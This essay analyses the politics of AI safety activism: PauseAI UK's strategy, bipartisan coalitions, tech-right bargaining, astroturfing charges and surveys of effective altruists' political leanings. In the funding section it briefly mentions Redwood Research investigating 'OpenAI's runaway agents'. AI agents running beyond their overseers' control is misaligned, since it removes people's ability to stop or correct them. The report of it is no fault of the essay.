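One difficulty is that the useful policies keep changing. A movement built in 2023 around stopping at GPT-4's level, or capping model training at 10^25 calculations, would by now be demanding something unworkable. Experts can change their minds quickly, but a crowd that has marched for a policy may see a change as betrayal. Leicht compares this to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one simple demand, and nobody could organise them around anything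 else afterwards.

Success is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and still know whether they are succeeding. Some apparent victories for AI safety might even be harmful. If companies stopped releasing their best models and used them only internally, the danger would become less visible to the public as it grew.

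A movement with outdated demands and no way to measure its progress will tend to follow its most popular members. Leicht expects general hostility to corporations to take over, particularly as the 2028 American election approaches, until the movement is "an everything bagel of populist commitments". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had similarly warned that PauseAI's attempted coalition of artists, environmentalists and ethics campaigners could end up fighting image generators, which have little to do with extinction, or supporting rules that only the largest companies could satisfy.

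The speeches in King's Cross look a lot like what Leicht predicted, but PauseAI's own demand did not change. That demand, for a pause in principle, contains no technical threshold that could go out of date. PauseAI UK also leaves the details of a treaty to organisations such as MIRI, so experts can revise the terms while protesters keep making the same demand. A worldwide ban on superintelligence is surely a more ambitious goal than leaving the European Union, although Leicht wrote that AI safety had no overarching goal as ambitious as that.

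PauseAI UK admits that it often has short-term reasons to water down its message. It also sees its name as protection against doing so, because it would be awkward for a group called PauseAI to stop asking for a pause.

Leicht's point about measurement has held up better. PauseAI UK tracks its progress by the number of politicians who sign its letters, the size of its protests and the number of chief executives who say they would accept a pause. These figures measure the strength of the campaign, and they would look just as good if a company were about to build something it could not control.

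Events later in the year are some evidence against capture. On 21 November, PauseAI held its own march from the BBC to Downing Street, which it called its largest yet. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at about 1,000. A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), put it in the hundreds and described a placard about the stupidest way to die. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along the same route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

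If Pull the Plug's supporters had taken over PauseAI, it should by then have been marching for their list of demands. PauseAI was still asking only for a moratorium on advanced AI, and that single demand seems to have drawn at least as many people as the coalition had in February. The comparison overstates the demand's appeal, because much of the turnout was due to alarming news that autumn. Nine months is also a short time for one group to take over another.

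### The appearance of astroturfing

Leicht's remaining argument is that even a movement that never drifted into generic activism could be accused of astroturfing, which means paying for a campaign and passing it off as spontaneous. In July 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht credits this largely to their belief that ordinary people really opposed the ban. Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced that opposition. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building a populist movement, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the angry phone calls as the donors' work.

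Leicht argues that politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 activists and instead treat them as a sample of a much larger public mood. Politicians learn very little from a sample that somebody has paid for, so exposing the paid support would damage the genuine support too. It would also hurt expert organisations that share the movement's donors. Research on the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's militant wing does to its moderate wing, suggests that moderates can benefit when the public sees the two as clearly separate. Leicht doubts that the public can separate groups that share funders and use the same name for their cause.

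This is not a very convincing description of the London groups. PauseAI UK's review put its costs at about £100,000 a year, with no secure funding after the middle of 2026, and an appeal to readers had raised roughly £5,000. These finances are not typical of a lavishly funded front group. The tens of thousands who joined in September did so after a researcher's resignation that PauseAI had not arranged. The accusation would be easier to make in the United States, where safety and populist groups had outspent the industry's super PACs by early November.

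Leicht would rather have separate organisations that each speak for a particular group, such as young people, workers or artists, and campaign on the part of AI policy that affects them. Leicht's model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by pairing its cause with laws against sexual images of children. Such groups would be harder to capture because they would never have promised to represent AI safety as a whole, and a mistake by one would not discredit the rest. Mad Youth Organise, with its proposed tax for mental health programmes, is already fairly close to this. Under Leicht's advice, it could still campaign against the technology companies, but PauseAI would not join its marches.

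## The case for keeping AI safety out of the left-right divide

Leicht's separate organisations could each speak to a different part of the public, but they would all have to lobby the same legislators. In the United States, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as Solender points out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators who vote. Unless one party wins a landslide, an international ban on superintelligence would need the votes of many senators from both parties.

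Presidents can do some things alone, but their successors can undo them. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Gaps like these would be especially damaging to a pause on AI, because a company might need only one to build the system the pause was supposed to prevent. If a pause lasted only while the party that introduced it held the White House, and each presidential election were a coin toss, the pause would have a one in eight chance of surviving three elections.

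A law is harder to undo than an executive order. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017. But by then millions of people stood to lose their health insurance, whereas people saved from a catastrophe by a pause on AI would have no way of knowing it. A hostile government could also keep the law and appoint a regulator who didn't enforce it.

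### The asteroid and the second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, gives the fullest advice on how to keep both parties' support. It opens with an astronomer who finds that an asteroid has an even chance of striking the planet in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention to spare for zoning, and they will start to think of the asteroid as one more political cause.

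The author accepts that AI safety advocacy involves politics, since regulating computing power and signing treaties are political acts. The essay uses "load-bearing" for the politics a movement needs to achieve its aim, and "hobby politics" for everything else, such as opinions on immigration, feminism, housing or the Middle East. Advocates share one reputation among people who don't yet agree with them, so each person's hobby politics does some harm to the whole movement.

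The essay proposes three rules:

1. Safety organisations should be formally nonpartisan. They should have no opinions on other subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety.
2. The more public someone's role in AI safety is, the more that person should keep other causes private.
3. Advocates should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right, because a universal message will not produce them by itself.

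The main worry about the omnicause, in which a movement expects its supporters to accept several unrelated positions, is also that it will alienate one party. If there are five positions and each independently puts off a fifth of the public, only about a third will accept all five. In practice, the same people tend to object to all five, so the movement loses fewer people overall. But most of them belong to one party, which is worse for a cause that needs 60 votes in the Senate.

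One reader applied the asteroid argument to two real activists. Greta Thunberg's move into other causes had made this reader wonder whether she still cared about the climate. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, posts about almost everything, but he posts about the climate nearly every day, and the reader had never doubted his sincerity about it. The author replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own causes by communicating badly, which is a different complaint. The comparison suggests that people can tolerate an activist taking up a second cause if the activist clearly keeps working on the first.

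It is harder to decide which political positions are essential to AI safety, because that depends on what makes AI dangerous. Mamdani's former campaign manager thinks the danger comes from unchecked corporate power, which makes laws on health insurance algorithms part of the main campaign. Someone who thinks it comes from the difficulty of controlling a superhuman mind will consider the same laws a side issue. The essay's distinction is a reason to leave the Middle East out of a speech about AI, but it can't settle most of the arguments that followed the London march.

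Another reader thought avoiding the left had already done harm. The reader argued that people worried about AI joined companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because they lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives, and became "enablers" of the AI race. The author answered that much of the left thinks AI is useless or worries only about its everyday harms, and that Republicans held power. Both could be right, since a movement can need Republican votes and more suspicion of its allies in business.

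### Whether activists polarised climate change

The essay's main evidence is that climate change became a partisan issue even though campaigning on it began with a universal message about saving the planet. The author gives three reasons. Fossil fuel companies had a lot to lose from carbon taxes and spent heavily on presenting the issue as left-wing. The remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled policies the left already wanted. Finally, activists took up so many other causes that sceptical Republicans concluded the climate was part of a package they disliked.

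The parties did divide over global warming. In the late 1990s, nearly half of Republicans and nearly half of Democrats told Gallup that its effects had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

Research supports the first two explanations fairly well. The sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 American organisations that opposed climate policy between 2003 and 2010. Their combined income was about $900 million a year, though many also worked on other subjects. In an experiment by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, Republicans were much more willing to accept climate science after reading about a free-market remedy than after reading about regulation.

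The explanation about undisciplined activists is weaker, partly because Thunberg began her school strike in 2018, a decade after the gap had opened. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found a more likely cause in news coverage. Climate reports prominently featured Democratic politicians, and Republicans became more doubtful partly in reaction to them. Al Gore, the most famous climate campaigner of those years, had been the Democratic candidate for president.

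If climate politics is a good guide, the essay's third rule matters more than the other two. A researcher's tweets about zoning probably do much less harm than having most of the cause's famous champions in one party. That would be a problem for advocates who are delighted to have Bernie Sanders's support, and it would weaken garrison's argument that a partisan champion does little damage to a popular cause.

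The American pattern is also not universal. A reader of the essay pointed out that almost half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action. The same reader suspected that AI would divide nationalists from internationalists instead. That split would hurt a treaty's chances but would not put all its opponents in one party.

### The 99-1 vote

The best evidence that the right can be an ally comes from the summer of 2025. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill, and the House passed it before many people noticed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the moratorium. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the Senate's version had only one penalty for states that regulated AI, which was exclusion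 from a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said it also put $42 billion in broadband money at risk.

Opposition to the AI moratorium was broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release about Cantwell's part in the fight, lists as opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first to demand that the Senate kill the provision. Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, also Republicans, rebelled too.

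Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter, tried to save it by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. They agreed to shorten it from ten years to five, with some exemptions. Steve Bannon and others then contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and she withdrew her support. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill* quotes her warning that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By about one in the morning, the moratorium's supporters knew they lacked the votes. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

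The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the agreement, because some senators, including Cruz, joined the winning side once they had lost. Few of the moratorium's opponents talked about extinction. The Texas state senator Angela Paxton wanted to protect a new state law on children's safety. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, organised the governors' letter to defend states' powers, and the letter also endorsed Trump's plan for American "AI dominance".

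A lopsided vote does not guarantee that the parties will stay united. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Eleven years later, the parties' voters were far apart on climate change. The 2025 vote does show that people with different reasons can stop the AI industry together. Passing a law is harder because they would have to agree on what it should contain.

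### Conservatives with their own reasons

Some conservatives worry about AI itself. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, he calls stopping reckless AI development "a human issue, not a partisan issue" and complains that a mostly left-leaning movement has neglected potential allies. Hawley told the same conference that Americanism and transhumanism could not coexist. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies objected that beating China offered nothing to families, and suggested working with trade unions.

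The most distinctive objection is religious. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's War Room podcast, called the attempt to build a greater mind one of the "most blasphemous endeavors" possible.

This is the kind of reason that the "second cause" essay says each side should have for itself. It may also last longer than a worry about one bill. But it is hard to reconcile with the hopes of many people in AI safety. They fear an uncontrolled superintelligence but would welcome a safe one, while Allen would presumably object to both.

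Other conservatives agree with the left about the dangers of AI but not about how to address them. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a group best known for disputing climate science, endorses Sanders's warnings about jobs, privacy and the power of technology executives. But because he believes in limited government, he is reluctant to call for new regulation. He wants developers to build protections for free speech and due process into AI systems, a much milder measure than a ban with prison sentences.

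Even so, the alliance has produced joint demands. The Future of Life Institute persuaded Bannon, Sanders, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to endorse one declaration of AI priorities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. In *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, Barrett (September 2026) reported that both men thought Washington was moving too slowly.

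These conservatives have had less success with Trump. On 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate vote, he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, as The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* recounts. On 18 May 2026, more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, asked him to require approval of dangerous new models before their release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes their complaint about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Four days later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that a different group of supporters had prevailed.

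Congress offered more hope that September, after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public about their own products. Solender describes several bills with sponsors from both parties:

- Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.
- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate.
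- Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had a broader regulatory bill called the Frontier Act.

Solender notes that Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines mainly in response to crises, as it did on infrastructure and semiconductors after the pandemic. But the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, indicated that the House would not act before its six-week election recess, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". AI safety advocates can clearly find allies on the right, but they may not be able to win over the Republicans who decide what reaches the floor.

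### Leicht's proposed deal with the tech right

Safety advocates could try to reach the "tech right", the technology investors and executives allied with Trump, such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, by bargaining with them. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht defends a deal in which safety advocates would accept federal preemption, a national law that overrides state AI laws. In return, the tech right would accept safety rules for the most advanced models. The policy writer Dean Ball had proposed a similar deal.

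Leicht thinks the tech right is weaker than it looks. It gives Trump money, expertise and business connections but few voters, so it does best on subjects that hardly anyone follows, such as cryptocurrency. As the public worries more about AI's effects on jobs or children, the tech right will have to fight other Republicans more often, and it isn't strong enough to fight safety advocates as well.

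The same logic explains why Sacks attacks effective altruists more than people far more hostile to technology. There are no effective altruists among Republican senators, so nobody important in the party takes offence. If he dismissed worries about jobs and mental health the same way, powerful Republicans would object.

Leicht argues that the tech right's likely replacements would be worse for safety advocates. Populist Republicans understand the technology less well, and Hawley can easily propose strict rules because he doesn't have to govern with them. While the tech right and the populists are both influential, their quarrel also gives outsiders a chance to block bad policies, as happened in 2025.

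Later events fit Leicht's forecast of declining influence, but they haven't clearly led to the worse policy he feared. By summer 2026, Sacks had moved to an advisory role and Sriram Krishnan, another tech-right adviser, had left the White House, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The administration had also become more willing to intervene, for example by restricting exports of models it thought dangerous.

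The deal has two other problems. First, Trump's December 2025 order targeted state laws without offering any safety rules in return, which suggests that the tech right hoped to get preemption without conceding anything. Congress still had preemption to offer, though, because an order cannot override state laws by itself. Second, Bannon, Hawley and the Republican governors had fought preemption. "Working with the right" is therefore not a single strategy, since an advocate who made the deal would gain one set of right-wing allies by betraying another.

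### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Much of the tech right sees AI safety as a well-funded campaign against technology, not as a cause that belongs to neither side. In November 2025, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and that he attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

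Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traces more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors, mainly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. She concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects to organisations that test one message after another to find whatever will turn the public against AI. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he thinks they are wrong. He cites a large British study in which warnings about extinction mostly failed, while warnings about warfare and the environment did better. He compares the effect of such messaging to the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which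 led to millions of deaths from dirtier fuels.

Ng's criticism is close to the asteroid argument, because an astronomer who polled the public on whether to talk about the asteroid, jobs or drinking water would also lose credibility. Campaigners can answer that everyone in politics tests messages, and that a true warning is useless if nobody listens. That is a fair defence of choosing which of their real concerns to emphasise, but not of claiming to worry about water when they privately think the worry is silly.

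The size of the funding is not in serious doubt. AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that another $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. Weiss-Blatt (2026) notes in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among existential-risk groups.

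Some AI safety money pays for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute told applicants it planned to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety videos and other digital media. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had about 8,000 views in total over 2025 and 2026, but one video it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reports that large sums were also going into elections by October 2026.

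Other spending figures cover more than AI advocacy. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) repeats a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump group, that effective altruists spent $5.9 billion over six years. That total includes left-of-centre political causes and general grantmaking, so it does not measure spending on AI. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion includes technical research, which does little to sway voters.

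The claim that this money created public distrust is an inference, and most of the evidence is against it. If donors had made the public afraid of godlike AI, extinction should be what frightens people most. But Ng's own evidence is that the extinction message failed, and a foundation that campaigns on AI safety found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concerns. Sacks's survey cannot isolate the effect of a few charities, because China differs from America in so many other ways.

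"Anti-technology" is also an odd description of donors whose fortunes partly depend on AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic. The industry's super PACs make a more plausible charge, that safety rules would favour Anthropic over its rivals. On the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of increasingly giving the same money to one another.

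### Humans First

The group Humans First is a good test of both the cross-party approach and the charge of astroturfing. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and the Center gave it a start-up loan. It had a left wing led by the progressive organiser Alexander McCoy and a right wing led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. In March, supporters of both wings met in a New York church hall.

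The experiment ended after a month, when Humans First became a purely conservative organisation in April with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and right worked in completely different ways, down to the words they used. Allen, who had helped start the group, left because he wanted it to stay nonpartisan. In Transformer's assessment, pressure from conservative critics also played a large part.

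The critics were not satisfied, and in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel calls the group a censorship vehicle that the effective altruist left built and disguised. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets disowned the group, and quotes a source saying nobody in it had any influence in the White House.

Schachtel is right about where the group came from. Coefficient Giving had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024, although Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz. She will not disclose the size of the loan, which makes suspicion reasonable, but calling the group's protests fake goes beyond the evidence. Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people standing in wildfire smoke and heavy rain at a protest against a data centre in New Jersey. Residents had already been fighting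 the data centre at council meetings, and those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First except its name. This was one protest, and Coefficient Giving also funds Transformer, but the group looks more like a donor-backed organisation joining existing anger than paying for it.

The episode also gives reason to doubt that a single neutral organisation can keep the support of both left and right. Separate groups that agree on one demand may last longer, though critics can still attack them over shared funders. Merve Hickok, who runs a group that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money on both sides had itself polarised the subject.

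### Whether public attention makes every issue partisan

The main objection to the cross-party view is that AI safety will eventually become partisan regardless of what its advocates say about other issues, such as housing. Once voters care enough about an issue, politicians have a reason to fight over it. Candidates in American primaries have to please their party's most committed voters, and with only two large parties, a dispute over AI is likely to become a dispute between them. People who say AI's boosters have already sided with the political right make a similar argument.

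Research on Congress gives this some support. The political scientist Frances Lee found that senators divided more along party lines on subjects that a president had taken up, even those with little ideological content, such as space exploration. Trump has taken up AI. In September 2026, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Forlini reports fears that such attacks could destroy the parties' emerging common ground. No rule for AI safety organisations can stop a president from making AI a partisan issue.

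Those who accept the argument tend to recommend working quietly. The writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias use the name "Secret Congress" for the many bipartisan laws that pass because hardly anyone is paying attention. Advocates could try to pass modest AI laws the same way before the subject becomes too prominent. But this approach is unlikely to produce a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and after 2026 AI may be too prominent for it to work.

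The moratorium fight is a problem for the strong version of this view. Leicht observes that the tech right stopped defending the moratorium when the public began to notice it, so public attention helped to unite the Senate against the industry. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s is another exception. Nuclear weapons were as prominent and divisive as any issue of that decade, yet in 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. The treaty was negotiated by Ronald Reagan, a conservative Republican who had spent years denouncing the Soviet Union.

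## Do AI safety communities lean left?

Conservative critics such as Jordan Schachtel treat effective altruism as part of the left, while Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace it to the libertarian mailing lists of the 1990s. Each side could find support in how members describe their own politics. Most effective altruists call themselves left or centre-left, but libertarians are one of the two largest political groups on LessWrong. Few people in either community call themselves conservative.

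### Effective altruists

The best source on effective altruists is the EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. Most editions include a political question on which people can place themselves between left and right or choose "libertarian" or "other". *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, reported on 3,567 people. Of those who answered the political question, 76.6% were left or centre-left and 2.9% were right-leaning.

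Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 edition, 70% were left or centre-left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% were right-leaning. There do not seem to be newer data on political views. Ballan still relies on the 2024 answers in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary from early 2026.

The decline was among people who called themselves "left", while the centre-left grew. One reader suspected that many left-wing members had quit over the movement's recent scandals. The survey team checked this by following people who had taken part in both years. Of 228 returning respondents who had chosen "left" in 2022, 61 (27%) now chose "centre-left", and hardly anyone moved the other way. People on the left were only slightly more likely than people in the centre to have dropped out of the survey (77% against 74%). Many of them seem to have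 stayed in the movement and changed their label, though people can stop answering surveys without leaving a movement, or leave it and keep answering.

### LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

*2022 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2023) reports on LessWrong's unofficial census, which is run by a pseudonymous volunteer. The census had only 186 respondents, of whom 165 gave a political label. Libertarians were the largest single group, with 56. There were also 45 liberals, 27 social democrats, 11 socialists and 2 greens, but only 3 conservatives and 3 reactionaries. About 52% of those who gave a label were left of centre, and under 4% were conservative or reactionary.

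Liberals overtook libertarians in the next two surveys:

| Survey | Answers | Liberal | Libertarian | Social democrat, green, socialist or further left | Conservative or reactionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 165 | 27% | 34% | 24% | 4% |
| 2023 | 493 | 32% | 25% | 34% | 3% |
| 2024 | 258 | 36% | 28% | 27% | 6% |

Anarchists and people with rarer labels make up the rest. Screwtape attributed the libertarians' lead in 2022 to a write-in option that might have split the liberal vote, but the small sample is a likelier explanation. Only ten people wrote in their own label, too few to erase the libertarians' lead of eleven.

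Screwtape opened another survey, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), in December 2025 and planned to publish an analysis in late January. LessWrong's *Surveys* page, which collects such posts, still listed no results from it in June 2026.

Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten emails its survey to every subscriber, so it gets far more answers. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) drew on 5,975 people, of whom 7.4% had a favourable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3% a year earlier. In the 2024 edition, nearly 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left half of a ten-point scale. Respondents who identified with LessWrong leaned a little further left than the others.

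It is hard to say how unusual this makes the blog's readers. The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American adults, uses a seven-point political scale with a middle option, whereas the ten-point scale used for the blog's readers forces moderates to pick a side. In November 2025 a LessWrong user compared the two groups by converting one scale to the other, but admitted that this was statistically unsound. Party labels don't help much either, because 44% of Americans in the General Social Survey called themselves independents. The comparison is more reliable on age. The average American respondent was 50, and the blog's readers were much younger.

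### Alignment researchers

Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals, and many LessWrong readers have ordinary programming jobs. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, separated people who work on AI safety from the rest. In 2024 it recruited about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work, mostly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible participant.

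About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent, but only about 55% of the alignment researchers did. Almost no one in either group was conservative (four researchers and two effective altruists).

AE Studio also gave both groups a questionnaire about moral values. Neither group valued tradition much. Effective altruists put more weight on compassion and leaned away from liberty, while researchers leaned towards it. This fits the lower share of progressives among researchers and suggests that the libertarian streak in early AI safety remains strongest among those who do the technical work.

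Age can't explain the gap between the groups. Most of the researchers were under 30 and most of the effective altruists were over 30, so if youth were the main influence, the researchers should have been more progressive. Sex may explain some of the gap, since 84% of the researchers were men, compared with 60% of the effective altruists, and men tend to be less left-wing than women in many countries.

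About two-thirds of the researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development, but only 55% were progressive. At least a quarter of the non-progressives, or a tenth of the whole sample, must therefore have supported a pause or slowdown too. So support was not confined to one political side, even in a group with almost no conservatives.

### People the surveys miss

These surveys rely on volunteers, and there is no membership list to check whether they are representative. Rethink Priorities suspects that less committed effective altruists are less likely to take part. The LessWrong samples are so small that a few dozen people can change the ranking. LessWrong had 16 conservative and reactionary respondents in both 2023 and 2024, but their share doubled because fewer people answered the second survey.

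The labels also mean different things in different countries, and only about half of LessWrong's respondents live in the United States. A Dutch reader of the 2022 EA results thought it was crazy to describe America's Democrats as left-wing. "Liberal" is even more ambiguous, because Australia's main party of the right is called the Liberal Party. "Classical liberal" and "social liberal" were both common write-in labels in the 2024 survey, probably because "liberal" alone was too vague for those respondents.

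The larger problem is that the people who read forums are often not the people who campaign. In the 2022 LessWrong survey, 32 people worked on AI, or 18% of those who named a profession. No published survey seems to cover PauseAI's members or ControlAI's staff, and nobody polled the mixed crowd that marched in London. The tens of thousands who signed up to PauseAI UK in September 2026 outnumber the respondents to any of these surveys and could have quite different politics from them.

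Even so, a flawed survey is often a better guide to a community's views than its loudest members. Alexander thought his comment section was full of people demanding harsher punishment for criminals. But in Astral Codex Ten's survey, 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less for a tenth offence. Most also wanted the police to leave a homeless encampment largely alone, except for people who harassed others or seemed mentally ill. Someone who read only the comments would have thought the readers were far more right-wing than they are, and a journalist who judges marchers' politics by their chants could make a similar mistake.

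### How much age and education explain

The average effective altruist in the 2024 survey was 32, and young people in most rich countries lean left. When a reader of the 2022 results suggested age might explain the skew, the survey team compared the movement's American members with other Americans. Of the American members, 77% leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to 1. Among Americans in Generation Z, 31% were Democrats and 17% were Republicans, a ratio of less than 2 to 1.

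The other 52% of Generation Z were independents. Many of them may lean left, but even if all of them did, the ratio would be only about 5 to 1. The results are similar for ideology. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 34% were liberal and 23% conservative, and most of the rest were moderates. Age therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

The ratio of 37 to 1 makes the movement look more lopsided than it is, because the EA Survey offers "libertarian" as a separate option. Some libertarians would have chosen "conservative" if the only options were "liberal", "moderate" and "conservative". In the full 2024 results, the ratio of left to right is about 16 to 1. Counting every libertarian as right-wing would lower the ratio to about 6 to 1, but that overstates the right's share, since many libertarians in these communities favour open immigration and legal abortion. Even 6 to 1 is well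 above the left-to-right ratio among young Americans.

Education does not obviously explain the gap. Among Americans with postgraduate degrees, 36% were liberal and 27% were conservative. Elite universities are further left, but the survey team doubted that they mattered much, because 61% of respondents in 2022 had gone to universities outside the world's top 250. The 2024 results weaken this argument. Almost 80% of the people who named a university that year had attended one in the top 200, and almost 30% one in the top 25. The movement can't have changed that much in two years, so the team must have counted differently, and education may explain more than the team thought.

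Cause and effect could also run the other way. If something about effective altruism appeals to people on the left, it will attract young graduates because many of them are already on the left.

### Why so few conservatives join

A centre-right libertarian who read *EA Survey 2022* pointed out that many people would take a similar imbalance in race or sex as evidence of discrimination. Effective altruists tended to prefer kinder explanations for the political imbalance, such as that liberals are more open-minded or care more about strangers. The reader saw some truth in these, but could imagine a world in which conservatives fed up with wasteful government had founded the movement and everyone was wondering where the liberals were.

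*Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025), a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 American adults, provides some evidence on whether conservatives dislike the ideas themselves. Between February and April 2025, people who had not heard of effective altruism read a few sentences about it, which mentioned poverty, factory farming and AI. Among Democrats, 67% liked the idea and 4% disliked it, while among Republicans, 50% liked it and 10% disliked it. Republicans' opinions had also fallen more than most since the previous summer.

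Democrats like the idea more, but half of Republicans like it too. An earlier survey by the same group suggested that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had come across effective altruism. Multiplying the differences in awareness and approval gives fewer than three interested Democrats for each interested Republican. The awareness gap has since narrowed somewhat, but only 1–2% of Americans have really heard of effective altruism, so the poll includes too few of them to measure the gap well.

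This calculation may understate self-selection. Joining a movement can mean changing careers or giving away a tenth of one's income, which takes more commitment than approving of a paragraph about charity. A modest difference in average opinion can become a large one among the few people committed enough to join.

Religion probably has a strong effect too. About 80% of effective altruists in 2022 were atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, and many American conservatives already give through their churches. One reader suggested reaching them with a separate charity that sewed Bible verses into its mosquito nets, which would be just as effective. Another reader thought Christian conservatives would need their own organisations anyway, run by people who think in terms of community.

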